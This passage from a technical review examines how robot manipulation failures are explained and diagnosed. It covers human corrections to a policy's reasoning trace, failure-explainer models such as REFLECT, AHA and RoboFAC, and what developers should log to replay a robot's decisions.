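The sentence implies a prediction that a developer can check. If the mug's shape led to the grasp from above, the arm should use that grasp less often on a box. If it also reaches for boxes from above, the remark about cylinders explains very little. Success with a new prompt based on the answer would be weaker evidence, because a prompt to grasp the mug from the side might help regardless of why the arm first reached from above.

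### What happened when people corrected the reasoning

In the best-known correction experiment on a robot arm, Zawalski and colleagues chose three tasks that were hard for their embodied chain-of-thought policy: putting a mushroom in a tall cup, picking up an unfamiliar object, and picking up any object that wasn't yellow.

In the corrected runs, a person watched the arm and could interrupt it once per attempt with a remark in ordinary language. The remark could be an order, such as "release the mushroom now!", or a fact, such as where the screwdriver really was or that the cup was a tall one. ChatGPT received the remark, the task and the policy's latest reasoning, and wrote a new trace in the policy's usual format. The policy then acted on the new trace for five steps before writing its own again. In this experiment, success rose from 32% to 80%.

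Zawalski and colleagues also gave one correction per attempt to OpenVLA, which writes no reasoning, and RT-2-X, a much larger Google policy. For these two policies, ChatGPT rewrote the instruction to include the correction. Neither benefited as much, so the pause or the person's good timing probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The main evaluation had 314 trials per policy, but the description of the correction experiment doesn't include a trial count. Success rates such as 30% and 42% in the main evaluation suggest only 10 or 12 trials per task with each camera position, so there were probably few corrected runs too. The team also chose tasks on which the policy had done badly, so chance may account for a little of the gain.

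The experiment is strong evidence that this policy acts on its reasoning text, at least when the text contains a usable correction. It doesn't show that wrong text caused the original failures, because a command like "Release the mushroom now!" would help even a robot whose reasoning contained no mistake. The examples in ChatGPT's prompt turn such remarks into a movement line, so that "close" becomes "Close gripper". The policy is most likely to follow that line because it restates the coming action.

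To find out how many failures came from false text, the researchers could separate the remarks that corrected a stated error, such as the screwdriver's position, from those that supplied a missing fact or gave an order, and compare the gains. They could also have ChatGPT rewrite the trace without any remark, to check whether the rewriting itself helped.

### Failure explanations from a separate model

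Many robots write no reasoning, and written reasoning can be wrong, so researchers have also built separate systems to explain robots' failures. An influential early example is *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023), which converts colour and depth images, sound and the robot's own state into a written timeline of what each object was doing. GPT-4 then goes through the robot's subgoals in order and judges whether each was achieved. At the first failure, it uses the timeline of earlier events to write an explanation. If every subgoal succeeded but the task failed, it looks for a mistake in the plan.

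In one example, a robot has to boil water and tries to put a pot on the stove at 44 seconds. The explanation is that the robot dropped the pot on the way, at 36 seconds. The evidence in the timeline is the sound of something falling and an empty gripper. A timeline that covered only the end of each subgoal would have included the empty gripper but not the fall.

Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, trained a single vision-language model to judge whether a step in a robot's task succeeded and, if not, explain why. The model takes a description of the step and a grid of still images, with one row per camera and one column per stage of the task. To make training examples, they used software that spoiled successful simulated demonstrations in one of seven ways, for instance by loosening the grip or swapping the target object.

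*RoboFAC* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that takes a video and a question, explains the robot's error and suggests a correction. The model was trained on simulated runs with six kinds of fault, from a skipped step to a badly timed movement. The full dataset contains 9,440 failed runs, 480 of them on a real arm.

| System | Source of the known cause | Who judged the explanation | Result |
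|---|---|---|---|
| REFLECT, by Liu and colleagues | Faults injected in simulation; staged failures on a real arm | People | Correct for 86 of 100 simulated failures and 22 of 30 real ones |
| AHA, by Duan and colleagues | Spoiled demonstrations; REFLECT's real failures | Claude 3 Sonnet, by comparison with a reference | Match of 0.77 out of 1 on new simulated tasks and 0.47 on real failures |
| RoboFAC, by Ye and colleagues | Faults injected in simulation; staged failures on a real arm | A language model, or a multiple-choice key | Average of 79 out of 100 over all question types |

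Only the top row measures how often the true cause was found. Its counts are calculated from the percentages that Liu and colleagues report. AHA's score measures how closely an explanation resembles the reference. On the real failures, AHA correctly judged whether a step had succeeded 64% of the time. RoboFAC's average includes questions about what the robot is doing and how the task breaks into steps, so a model can raise its average without diagnosing a failure. GPT-4o also wrote RoboFAC's reference explanations, using the video and a description of the injected fault, and people then screened them. On real videos, RoboFAC led GPT-4o by only three points, 69 to 66.

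REFLECT did worse on the real robot arm than in simulation because it depended on image detectors that made mistakes. In simulation, Liu and colleagues gave it the true identity and state of every object. Removing sound also reduced the number of real execution failures it explained correctly, from 11 of 16 to eight. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024), which compares a newer system with REFLECT, had to run REFLECT without sound because the robot had no microphone.

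An explanation can also help a robot recover from an error. With REFLECT's explanations, a planner produced new plans that completed the task after 79% of simulated execution failures, compared with 42% without them. In one case, a robot couldn't put a mug in a coffee machine because a cup was already there. The planner had the robot move the cup first when given the explanation, but repeated the original plan without it.

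RoboFAC's corrections also helped a real arm, but the gain is less clear. With up to four corrections per trial, the arm succeeded 61% of the time on four tasks, against 48% when it retried without corrections and 56% with corrections from GPT-4o. The reported rates suggest 20 trials per task, so the lead over GPT-4o would be about four successes in 80. Corrections such as which direction to move worked better than revised lists of steps. The arm usually moved in the right direction but responded little to exact distances.

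Newer explainers tend to have narrower outputs that software can use directly. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) describes a model that classifies the outcome shown in a video, picks one of four faults (a misplaced hand, a weak grip, a hand that opens when it shouldn't, or one that closes late), and writes a correction in a fixed format. *ProTracer* instead expands the input, adding the robot's internal readings to the video because a camera can miss a late or weak grip.

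### Why an outside explanation is a hypothesis

In the moka pot example, REFLECT would probably find the missed grasp, because the subgoal "pick up the moka pot" ends with nothing in the gripper. It would have no information about the false sentence in the policy's trace, so it could explain the missed grasp but not why the policy went on to the stove.

The same limit applies to the grasp itself. An explainer may correctly report that the hand closed 3 cm to the left of the handle, but the video could look the same whether the policy misjudged the distance, copied a habit from its demonstrations, or responded to a reflection on the pot. An explanation that picks one of these causes is a hypothesis, and testing it requires access to the policy.

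Researchers can score the physical part of an explanation by injecting a known fault. If a program moved the hand 3 cm to the left, "the hand was too far left" is right and "the grip was too weak" is wrong. But when a learned policy misses, no program has moved its hand, so a high score on injected faults doesn't show that an explainer can find out why the policy missed. To measure that, researchers could inject faults into the policy's own workings, for example by blurring one camera or changing one label in its trace, and ask the explainer which change they made.

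An injected fault isn't always the cause of the failure either. In *Which Hand Was Late?*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) studied this with two simulated arms at a locked door. One arm turns a key that springs back when released, and the other has to push the door while the key is turned. The push must also exceed a force that varies between attempts and that no sensor measures. A program ran 758 attempts and injected faults into many of them, for instance by delaying one arm or making the push too shallow.

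The same disturbance led to different kinds of failure, and ten attempts succeeded despite a delay. The researchers therefore identified the cause of each failure from the recorded positions and forces rather than from the disturbance. In 119 attempts, they found both that the arms were out of sync and that the push was too weak.

They confirmed this by replaying each of the 119 attempts with the timing corrected, the force the lock needed lowered, or both. The door opened in three attempts when only the timing was corrected, in none when only the force was lowered, and in all 119 when both were changed. An explainer that attributed the failures to timing would have been right about every attempt, but a developer who then corrected only the timing would have fixed almost none.

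Some causes leave no trace in the recording. When the hand with the key was late, the other hand pushed equally hard on every such attempt at a given door. Whether that push would have been strong enough depended only on the lock, so an explainer could only guess whether it was. Bonin and colleagues found that allowing for this uncertainty works well. A repair strategy that always named a single cause opened the door within two tries after 211 of 386 failed attempts. One that corrected whatever the recording supported, and then corrected both timing and force if the door stayed shut, opened it after 297. A strategy given the true cause did no better within two tries.

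The study also tested Qwen3-VL 8B, a vision-language model, as an explainer. The model received two camera frames and a yes-or-no question about whether a particular hand had been late. Its score was how often it ranked an attempt with that fault above one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across three wordings of the same question, the score ranged from 0.47 to 0.98 for the hand with the key and from 0.37 to 0.97 for the pushing hand.

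A probe on the model's internal activity identified the late hand at about 0.98 in both cases, so that activity contained the information even when the model's answer was no better than a guess. Showing the model a successful attempt beforehand raised its typical result to 0.97 for the hand with the key and 0.79 for the other. A developer using such a model should at least ask the question in several wordings and distrust an answer that changes with the wording.

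### Whether explanations help people find the fault

Liu and colleagues hope that failure explanations will spare users from reading long logs. They cite a 2021 study by Das, Banerjee and Chernova as evidence that good explanations help people without technical training understand a failure and assist the robot. Their own experiments, like those on AHA and RoboFAC, measured the quality of the explanations and the robot's recovery, but not whether a person found the fault faster.

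Zawalski and colleagues' correction experiment involved human operators, and the reasoning trace clearly gave them a way to change the robot's behaviour. But this experiment also leaves open whether the trace helped them work out what was wrong, because they could watch the arm reach for the wrong object and no second group worked without the trace.

These experiments also can't show what happens when an explanation is fluent but false. REFLECT's human judges had to decide whether each explanation was correct, whereas a user reads an explanation because they don't know the cause. A developer who believed a plausible explanation such as "The gripper slipped because the pot was wet" might spend a week working on the grip before checking the camera.

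Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by injecting faults into a robot and giving three groups of developers the same failed runs. The first group would get only the video and sensor log, the second would also get a correct explanation, and the third would also get a fluent explanation that names the wrong part. Researchers would record how long each developer took, which part they blamed and how confident they were. If the third group did worse than the first, the false explanations would have misled them.

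Such a study should also measure trust, since Liu and colleagues name greater trust as a long-standing aim of research on robot explanations. If false explanations increased people's willingness to run the robot again as much as correct ones did, the explanations would be making people more confident without making them better informed.

### What to record for a later investigation

A developer can replay a decision only if the robot saved what went into it. The table lists the minimum to save for a robot that writes reasoning.

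| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Camera frames, robot state and instruction, exactly as the policy received them | Cropping or compression may have removed the detail that mattered |
| The reasoning as generated, with the time of writing | Some policies reuse lines for several steps, and a later answer to a question is a different kind of evidence |
| Version of the model and of the software around it, with all settings | An update may remove the error or change its cause |
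| Random seed | The policy samples its text, and often its movements too |
| The action chunk, both as ordered and as carried out | A gripper can receive the order to close and still fail to grip |
| Joint positions, finger width and contact forces for every arm, with sound if available | These readings settle questions such as whether the hand was empty |

All of these records need a common clock. In the study of the locked door, joint positions identified the late hand almost perfectly when both arms followed a fixed schedule. When the arms started at random times, a simple reading of the same positions did no better than chance. The difference between the two starting times still identified the late hand almost perfectly, but a developer can calculate that difference only if both arms' records share a clock.

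Good records can be small. For the relevant part of each attempt, the joint data for both arms took up 6.5 kilobytes and the camera images took up 486 kilobytes. A robot with little storage could keep the joint data for every run and save full video only around failures, if it holds recent frames in memory until it is clear whether the run has failed.

The developer should test the records before relying on them. Bonin and colleagues replayed all 758 attempts in a simulator from the recorded actions, and the joint positions, forces and images matched the originals exactly. On a real robot, the developer can usually recompute the decision but not recreate the scene. With the saved inputs, model and seed, the policy should write the same text and output the same action chunk as before. If it doesn't, something that affected the decision is missing from the log, and a replay with edited text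 can't be trusted until the developer finds it.

A recomputed decision covers only the next action chunk. For the moka pot, that may be enough to show whether the hand starts back towards the pot or continues to the stove. To learn whether the corrected arm would then have lifted the pot, the developer has to recreate the scene in a simulator or on the table, with the pot and gripper in their logged positions.
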